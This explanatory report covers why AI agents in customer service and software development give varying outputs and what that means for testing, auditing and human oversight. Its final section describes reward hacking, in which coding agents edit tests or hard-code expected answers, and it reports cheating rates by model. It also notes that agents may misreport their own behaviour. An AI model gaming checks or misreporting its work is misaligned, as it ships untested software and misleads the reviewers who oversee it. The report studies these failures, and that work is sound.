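# Non-deterministic AI systems in service delivery and the limits of human oversight

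## What is a non-deterministic AI system, and what does it mean to oversee one?

A non-deterministic AI system is one whose output can differ between runs on what its user sees as the same input. Systems built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar products, are usually non-deterministic, and organisations now use them to write software, process documents and answer customers. Human oversight means people monitoring, approving, correcting, overriding or stopping an automated system. Non-determinism matters for oversight because many of the checks organisations run on software rely on a program behaving in use as it did in testing.

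The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI-based systems* (2020), a technical report by two international standards bodies. A deterministic system always produces the same outputs and final state from a given set of inputs and starting state, while a non-deterministic system does not always do so. A customer who types the same sentence twice has little control over the starting state, because the earlier conversation or the shop's records may be different. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists such differences, along with randomness in the model itself, as reasons why prompts that look identical can lead to different actions. An engineer who could see the whole system might call some of these cases deterministic, but the distinction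 makes no practical difference to the customer, and often none to the shop.

### One refund, two systems

A service is continuing work that an organisation does for customers, citizens or other organisations, together with the software and staff behind it. The returns desk of an online shop is a small example. Suppose a customer wants to return a steel water bottle that cost $54.04. The order comes from a simulated shop that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses to test AI agents.

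A rule-based program handles the request with a form. The customer enters an order number and picks "return" from a menu. The program looks up the order, checks that its status is "delivered" and that the purchase is less than, say, thirty days old, and marks the order "return requested". Given the same form and the same records, it does the same thing every time, and a programmer can point to the line of code that caused each refusal.

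An AI agent starts from a message in the customer's own words. It is a language model run in a loop with tools, which are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as "look up order" or "issue return". A language model is an AI model that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the agent's loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

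In the water bottle example, the model first produces a call to look up the order, and the harness runs the call and returns the record. The model then produces either a question to the customer ("Shall I go ahead?") or a call to the returns tool, and finally a closing message. In the simulated shop, the same database call on the same records always gives the same result, but almost everything around the database can vary. The agent may treat the message as a return, an exchange or a complaint. It may look up the wrong order, apply the wrong paragraph of the shop's policy, or skip the question to the customer.

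Yao and colleagues put some rules into code, so that using a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. They put other rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before a return, only in a written policy that the agent has to follow without any such check. An agent that issues a return without asking breaks the policy but can still leave the database in the state that the test counts as correct.

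Errors can also occur when no money moves. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but a larger refund needs approval from the finance department, and no such approval exists. The customer demands far more than the agent may offer. The agent makes an error if it promises the refund, or if it claims to have passed the request to Finance when it has not. The form-based program cannot make these errors because it can only display sentences that somebody wrote in advance.

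This flexibility helps with requests that few menus cater for. The customer in the original test, for example, also wants to swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions and, if the shop allows only the return or the exchange, to do whichever saves more money. Organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 mostly gave up some of this flexibility for control by limiting customer-facing agents to narrow, high-volume jobs, giving them a handbook of procedures to follow, and having them refuse to answer when no source supported an answer.

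### Variation, wording and time

If the agent refunds one customer but not another with the same case, the cause may be variation between runs, sensitivity to wording or change over time. These are separate properties that need separate tests, although people often call all three "unpredictability".

An AI system can produce different results on the same task even when nothing visible has changed between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks, five times each. They set the randomness in the choice of tokens to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and results still differed. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, as do five failures,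 while three successes out of five score 0.04. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund every time is therefore perfectly consistent by this measure. Consistency was modest for every model, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks.

An average success rate does not show how consistently an agent performs the same task. Yao and colleagues proposed instead to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. In 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of getting a task right eight times in a row was only about 25 percent. Those scores are now out of date, but they show how the two measures differ. If the agent had had the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time. So it was dependable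 on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others, and a single success rate could not identify which tasks were which.

An AI system may also respond differently when the same request is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer writing "cancel my subscription" and another writing "end my plan". They had a model write five paraphrases of every task and compared success on the paraphrases with success on the originals. The drop in success varied widely among the models tested. Most handled tool failures and new data formats well, but rephrased requests less well. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise separates consistency on identical inputs from robustness to rephrasing, because an agent can have one without the other.

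A fully deterministic system can have this fault too. It might grant every refund request that contains the word "leaks" and refuse every one that contains "drips", while always giving the same answer to the same sentence. Predictability, meaning how well people can foresee a system's behaviour, is therefore different from determinism. A system whose outputs vary can still be predictable enough to be useful if the organisation knows how often it errs and on which cases.

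The third possibility is drift, a change in a system's behaviour or accuracy over weeks or months. A supplier may replace the model, or customers may start asking about products that nobody considered during testing. Some agents also store notes on past cases, which can change their behaviour without anyone editing the software. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes an agent that has memories of full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods, against the returns policy. In another scenario, a series of small refunds granted to save effort becomes a general rule that customers can exploit.

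### What conventional software assurance relies on

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system meets stated requirements. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers do this for systems such as aircraft controls. The engineers identify what could go wrong and write requirements that rule it out. They turn the requirements into a specification of what each part must do, then build the system. Finally, they check that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the finished system satisfies the specification, and that anything extra in the system, such as an unused part of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. For the refund program, a requirement might be that no customer gets back more than they paid. The specification would then name the two amounts to compare, and a reader could find the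 comparison in the code.

Testing supplies part of the evidence. A tester sets up known conditions, gives the program a known input and compares the result with the expected one. According to Firesmith and Binder (2016) in *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, many developers assume that they control the conditions and inputs, that each test has one right outcome, and that it will therefore always give the same result. Testing and the engineering process together rely on four things: a written specification, repeatable tests, faults that engineers can reproduce to find their cause, and a system that changes only when somebody changes it on purpose.

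Variation between runs weakens the second and third supports, repeatable tests and reproducible faults. A passed test shows only one of the results the system could produce. If a customer complains that the agent promised a refund, staff may resend the same message twenty times and never see the promise. They then depend on logs, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe as often bulky, repetitive and loosely structured.

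Sensitivity to wording undermines the specification. A shop writes its rules in terms of meaning ("a customer may return a delivered item"), but the agent's behaviour depends partly on phrasing, and no tester can list every way of asking for money back. A test may give the same result every time and still reveal little about how the agent will respond to the next customer. Drift undermines the assumption that the system changes only when someone deliberately changes it, so all earlier evidence can go out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that any forecast from test results assumes the future will be like the past.

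Ordinary software does not always meet these assumptions either. Programs that do several things at once sometimes fail only when two events coincide, and Firesmith and Binder describe these bugs as rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce. But with ordinary software, engineers can rely on their understanding of the design as well as on tests. Without other information, a system that has run for a given time without failure has roughly even odds of lasting as long again. Tests alone would need around 115,000 years to support a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so aircraft engineers rely on understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for systems based on machine learning, whose behaviour comes from training examples and not from a readable design. A refund desk can tolerate a far higher failure rate than an aircraft, but even a claim of one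 error in a thousand requires test cases drawn at random from realistic use and a sound way to mark each answer.

### In the loop and on the loop

Someone who has checked the rule in the form-based program has in effect checked every refund it will ever issue, while approving one of the agent's refunds checks only that refund. This is much of the reason organisations want people present while agents work.

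Human oversight can take two forms. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. For example, an agent prepares a refund and a clerk releases the money. Some papers, including *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), also use the phrase for people who give feedback or label data. With a human on the loop, the agent issues refunds by itself while a supervisor watches and can step in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both forms, along with audits afterwards and a way to reverse the agent's actions. They also suggest an automated reviewer, which is a second program or model that checks an AI system's actions before or after they take effect.

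In its AI playbook for public bodies, the UK Government (2025) accepts that nobody can review a chatbot's replies in real time. It moves human control to other stages through full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users' complaints to trigger a human review.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It is distinct from oversight, though the two are easily confused. The clerk who pressed "approve" may have had no say in which model the shop bought or how many requests arrive in an hour, yet is the obvious person to blame. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent should have a party answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it.

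### What a reviewer needs

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), say that a decision still counts as fully automated if a person routinely applies a machine's output without any actual influence on the result. The EDPS's advice in its 2025 paper and its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) can be summarized as five conditions for real oversight: information, time, competence, authority and a working means of intervention.

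A clerk asked to approve a $54.04 refund cannot judge the request without the order record, the customer's messages and the policy clause the agent applied. The agent's summary is not enough on its own, because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The clerk also needs time. A clerk who reviews 400 requests in an eight-hour shift with no breaks has 72 seconds for each. The EDPS checklist therefore includes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review.

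Competence requires knowledge of both the subject and the system. The clerk must know the returns policy well enough to notice a misapplied clause, and must know how this agent tends to fail. The checklist suggests occasionally testing how staff decide without the system's help.

Authority means the clerk may reject the system's output, or halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without being penalised. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

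The last condition depends partly on engineering. A stop button is little use once the money has left the account. The shop also cannot count on the agent to pass hard cases to a person. Unless its designers have built in a way to do this, a system may carry on despite high uncertainty.

Even with all five in place, the clerk may still miss errors because of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong) or approval fatigue (declining attention after many requests for approval). The five can also lapse when the model changes, because a new version may fail in ways that the clerk's training did not cover. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to re-examine their oversight whenever they update the system. It also considers a system unready for use if it needs frequent human correction to avoid harm.

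## Why does the same request produce different results?

The same request can produce different results because software picks each token partly at random, rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on how busy the server is, and the data, instructions and software around the model change. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, a developer who switches off the random choice still gets variation from rounding and from changing data.

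### Sampling and temperature

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random.

Suppose the refund agent has only three possible next tokens, "approve", "ask" and "refuse", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the formula doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, giving probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Two runs on the same message would pick the same token about 51 percent of the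 time at T = 1 and about 77 percent of the time at T = 0.5.

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Developers often chose this setting because they wanted repeatable output, but suppliers did not promise it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its guide to Claude Opus 5 that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Since Claude Opus 4.7, its service has returned an error if a developer sets a temperature other than the default. A shop that builds its refund agent on one of these models therefore has to accept sampled output.

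For a time, OpenAI let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but it offered repeatable results only on a "best effort" basis. Microsoft warned customers that replies could vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration were the same.

### Rounding and busy servers

Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same request often produces different text. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains the effect with decimal numbers that keep only three significant digits. For example, the true sum of 1230, 1, 4 and 4 is 1239. A program that adds them from left to right gets 1231, which rounds to 1230,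 then 1234, which rounds to 1230, then 1234 again, which rounds to a final answer of 1230. A program that adds them in pairs gets 1230 from the first pair, after rounding, and 8 from the second, and their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240.

The order of addition can depend on how many requests a server is handling. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, because the chips that run language models (graphics processing units, or GPUs) are most efficient when they do a lot of work at once. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a row of four numbers. A single row would leave part of the chip idle, so the software splits it. One unit adds the first pair, another adds the second, and the results are then combined. If there are four rows, each unit has enough to do and adds whole rows from left to right. With the rounding above, the same row would come to 1240 on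 a quiet server and 1230 on a busy one. Real differences are far smaller, usually in the last binary digits.

Thinking Machines concluded that the changing batch size is the main cause of the variation. Many engineers have instead blamed parallel units on the chip, which finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in that order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation. Thinking Machines tested this idea by multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and got exactly the same result each time. The server produces exactly the same replies when given exactly the same set of requests, but each customer sees only one of those requests, so the rest act as a hidden input. No text passes from one customer's request to another's.

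A tiny numerical difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show this with two runs of a model on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The model computes each token from the text so far, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

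Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight gave as "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference was harmless.

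Rounding can also change whether answers are right. In a study presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of 9 percent, but the set has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning varied more than the other two, at least on the competition problems. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation but doubled memory use and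 running time.

### The price of repeatable output

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the rewritten kernels, which some tuning reduced to 42.

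Later work has reduced this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order kernels could reduce the number of requests a server handles by up to 74 percent on large models. They kept the fast kernels and controlled the batch instead. Their system processes each new prompt alone, then adds dummy entries to the batch to keep its size constant while the model generates text. It handled between 15 and 324 percent more work than the fixed-order approach. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. Its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, while the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

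An organisation could also make only some of its requests repeatable, such as those that move money. *LLM-42* (2026) allows this by generating text at full speed, checking it with a fixed order of addition, and redoing any tokens that differ. But when Xin and colleagues tested their own version of LLM-42, it was slower than using Detent to make every request repeatable, even when only 2 percent of requests needed to be.

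By late 2026, repeatable output was practical for an organisation that ran its own model. However, Zhao and colleagues' system guarantees identical output only if the hardware, the software version and the way the model is divided among chips all stay the same, and Xin and colleagues' system has similar limits. An organisation that rents a model from a supplier controls none of these conditions.

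In tests by Xin and colleagues, most of the variation that the repair removes was in phrasing. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. With standard software, load alone changed the text of the reply on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but it changed the final answer on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). Average accuracy moved by at most 0.3 percentage points. Differences this small would be trivial for a chatbot that explains delivery times, but they might matter to a shop that decides 10,000 refunds a week.

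### Different words, data and software

Even when its arithmetic is repeatable, a model gives the same reply only if the whole input is the same. A customer who rewords a request gives the model different tokens, which changes every score it computes afterwards. A programmer can map two phrasings to one menu item and be certain that both run the same code, but a language model produces the same result for both only to the extent that training has made it do so.

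The input also includes material the customer did not write. Before the model runs, the harness may add the order record, a page from the returns policy and notes from earlier conversations. If a manager edits the policy at noon, the same message can rightly get a different answer in the afternoon. Other changes are harder to justify. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which seven systems answered questions from stored information containing competing facts. Their average accuracy was 27.9 percent, and it fell further when later information revised earlier facts. The survey also cites evidence that agents become less reliable as irrelevant past sessions accumulate in storage, long before the storage is full. An agent could therefore get worse at handling returns as its records of past returns build up.

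Suppliers also change their models, and instructions that worked with one version may fail with the next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (2026) warns that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Fable 5.1 but does not stop Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort or above. A request that relied on this line to stay within a small output limit can now run out of tokens before the model produces any reply. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 says that models from Opus 4.7 on follow instructions more literally and do not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. If a shop's handbook tells the agent to get confirmation before a return, an older model may also have done so before an exchange, but a newer one may not.

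These changes at least come with a new model name and a guide. OpenAI told users of its seed setting that it might also change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

The model file is only one part of what produces an answer, and the software around it also affects the result. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a fixed file, loaded onto thousands of identical servers, and that the company saw nowhere that drift could happen. The programmer Simon Willison published the reply on his blog. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the surrounding software that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

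The earliest fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original, so some users got poor replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

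Another fault began on 25 August, when an incorrect server setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The last fault appeared when new code, meant to improve how Claude selects tokens, exposed an error in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the error until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had solved the underlying problem.

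Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. The early complaints looked like normal user feedback. The company's tests were noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports pointed to no single cause. The compiler error was especially hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

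Noise could hide the misrouting in early August. Even if every misrouted reply had been useless, the average success rate on Sonnet 4 would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The small models that Yuan and colleagues tested varied by about that much on the 500 maths problems when only the hardware and batch size changed. A single changed output from a deterministic system is evidence that something has changed, but when outputs always vary a little, a real fault can look like ordinary variation until it is large or many people complain.

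### How errors add up in agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one request, so small error rates matter more. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. An agent that succeeds at 99 percent of steps would complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses this compounding to explain why agents that are reliable on short tasks can fail almost every time on long ones.

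The same formula also shows how a small improvement in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a given level s. This number is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance of success falls to 50 percent after 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, this takes 693 steps. But the formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that one step's success does not affect the next, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

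Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy per step changes over the course of a task. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best one in this test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers then inserted different shares of wrong totals into the conversation history, and the models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. One mistake made the next more likely, so the simple formula was too optimistic for these models.

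Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn in 2025. Most leading models now reason at length, so for them the assumption that agents cannot recover may be the more doubtful one.

An agent that opens the wrong order may notice that the name does not match and look again. If agents caught and repaired 80 percent of their errors, 99 percent accuracy per step would effectively become 99.8 percent, and the chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 61 to 90 percent. *The Horizon Gap* gives reasons to doubt that agents catch that many unaided. It cites a comparison of older models in which the strongest fixed only 16.7 percent of its own reasoning errors without outside help. At that rate, the chance of completing 50 steps would be about 66 percent. Agents do better when they have something external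 to check against, such as a database error after a refund to an unknown card, but misreading a paragraph of the returns policy produces no error message.

Steps also differ in how much they matter, and some are unnecessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the formula gives a 37 percent chance of completing 98 steps without an error, but the outcome of this run depended on those two actions. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so the number of steps depends partly on the errors. The 61 percent figure illustrates how accurate each step of a long task needs to be, but it is a poor forecast of how any particular agent will perform. An organisation that wants a forecast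 has to measure success on whole tasks.

### Does non-determinism matter?

Steven Sklar, who manages software infrastructure, used to object to AI-written software because the same prompt could produce different code. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026), he explains why he changed his mind. He argues that the result has to be exact, but there are endless correct ways to reach it, and human programmers have always taken different ones. He recommends having models write deterministic tools, which agents can then call to get the same result every time.

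This argument is strong when someone can check the result before it is used and the result then stays fixed. Two versions of the refund program might share no code and still pass all the same tests. The argument is weaker when the model's output is itself the decision. Suppose the shop allows a goodwill credit of between $5 and $15. If an agent gives one customer $5 and another with the same complaint $15, it has broken no rule. A test that checks each decision separately would pass both, so the unfairness is visible only when someone compares them.

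Audit is the other main reason to want repeatability. Xin and colleagues point out that with repeatable serving, anyone with the same set-up can rerun a request and check the reply bit for bit. A good log already records what the agent told the customer, but rerunning the request can show that the log is genuine. It also lets an investigator change one detail, such as the customer's name, and see whether the decision changes. If identical requests produce different output, the investigator needs many runs of each version to tell a real effect from chance. Thinking Machines also rejects the attitude that a bit more randomness is harmless because these systems are already probabilistic, since this can lead engineers to ignore real bugs.

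Repeatability helps equal treatment less than it seems to, because two customers almost never send the same message. It also doesn't make a system accurate. In Xin and colleagues' test, one of the built-in deterministic modes produced exactly the same text at every level of load and scored 93.63 percent with one of the models, so that model got the same 84 or so problems wrong each time.

An agent that always gives the same reply to the same message can still be unpredictable on new messages, because a small change in wording can tip a near-tie between two tokens. For example, a refund agent that always takes the highest-scoring token might score "approve" at 2.00 and "refuse" at 1.99 for one customer's message, so it approves the refund every time. Another customer sends the same message with an extra comma, which happens to raise the score for "refuse" to 2.01, and the agent now refuses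 every time. A tester would have to try many different messages to find out how often the agent goes wrong on new ones, just as with an agent whose answers vary.

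## What happens when AI agents build and change the software behind services?

An organisation can have a model write its refund program instead of letting the model decide each refund. People can then check the program before any customer depends on it. Steven Sklar's argument that non-determinism doesn't matter is strongest in this situation. How much the check helps depends on how well people do it and on whether the agent has another way to reach the live service.

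### From request to live service

Suppose the shop wants to give loyalty scheme members 60 days to return goods, while everyone else keeps 30. A developer describes the change to a coding agent in ordinary language. The agent reads the relevant files in the repository, which holds the program's code and its history, and drafts a plan. It then edits the code, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. Once the tests pass, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main copy of the code, with every added and deleted line marked. If a reviewer approves, other software builds the new version and installs it, often first in staging (a test copy of the service) and then in production (the version customers use).

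A person can check an agent's work when setting its permissions and standing instructions, when reading its plan, while it runs, when reviewing the pull request, and before the release. An organisation can require or skip any of these checks. Some teams at the British Home Office already work like product owners, who decide what the software should do, and let AI take the developer's role.

### More code and slower reviews

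Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Google is not typical. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 repositories, which estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

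The best evidence on code review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which is based on records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which let the economists separate the tools' effect from general trends. Agents made developers more productive at writing code, but only part of this gain carried through to finished software because reviews became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

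*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools, and 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from these findings.

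None of these figures is a defect rate. The revisions in Chen and Stratton are problems that reviewers raised, so they give little information about the faults that reviewers missed. Revisions could rise because agents write worse code or because people review it more strictly.

In the survey that Kerner reports, 47 percent of respondents said that their organisations also relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than those of AI agents. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more, on average, than the human suggestions did.

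### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly. The three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

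The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, corrected its plans, and split work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. One developer had found that correcting a misdirected agent did not work, so it was better to stop it and start again.

The developers had most to say about reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they had not written it. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. To cope, they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries, lists of changes and diagrams that the agent had produced. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar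 to them. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents work too fast and produce too much for anyone to follow completely, so people with limited time and attention settle for a good-enough review, as they do with many other decisions.

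Full review was possible for at least one participant in the study, a developer who reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that rely on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Another participant does not check every step because doing so "is not scalable if I have to move fast". Shortcuts in review may be necessary at a given speed, but an organisation can choose to go slower or ask its agents for less code.

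The researchers disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, and they settled this by looking at the developers' motives. Motives can explain why people skim, but they don't show how many errors get through, which interviews cannot measure.

Checking tests is a better shortcut than checking a plan, because tests run the actual code while a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. One developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later in another. Skimming matters little for a throwaway prototype, and several participants relaxed their checks for that kind of work, but it matters more for a program that pays refunds. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review, so the same habits would work less well on longer tasks.

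### A fixed program from a varying author

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the British government's central technology team, addresses variation in AI responses in its *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants, updated in December 2025. GDS says a team's code and build pipeline (the automated steps that turn code into a running service) should never rely on a specific response to a prompt unless the team will test the responses extensively and accept frequent breakage. However, the same page calls the output of coding assistants "deterministic and testable".

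The two statements are compatible if one is about the model's next reply and the other is about code that a team has already accepted. A tester can try the accepted program for the 60-day rule on days 30, 31, 60 and 61, and the results hold until somebody changes the program. But Sklar's argument fails if the shop's pipeline uses a model to rewrite the returns rules for every release, because each release may then contain a program that nobody has tested.

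The GDS rules also rely on a lot of human checking. Developers should commit only code they understand, at least one colleague should review every merge into the main copy, and each change should be small. A developer who learned a programming language last month will struggle to understand the code they approve in it.

### When passing tests mislead

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. For the new returns rule, the tests might check that a member can return goods on day 45 and that a non-member cannot. A program that lets members return goods for ever would pass both. A test for day 61 would expose the mistake.

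Missing requirements are harder to handle. Suppose a customer buys a water bottle and joins the loyalty scheme 40 days later. If nobody has said which limit applies, the agent has to pick one. No test fails either way, and the reviewer may not notice that there was a choice. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed suggested that people take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code, provided that the tests capture exactly what the designers want. That condition is hard to meet, because the shop would have to write down everything the service must do, including security and performance requirements that experienced developers often consider without being asked.

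An agent can also make the tests pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It might write code that recognises the order numbers in the tests and returns the expected answers, or it might edit the tests. Reviewers at NIST, the US standards agency, confirmed cases in which agents solved test problems by finding information they should not have had.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the American security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Averaged over the scenarios, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.1 percent for the older Claude Opus 5, so replacing one model with another from the same supplier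 can change the risk considerably.

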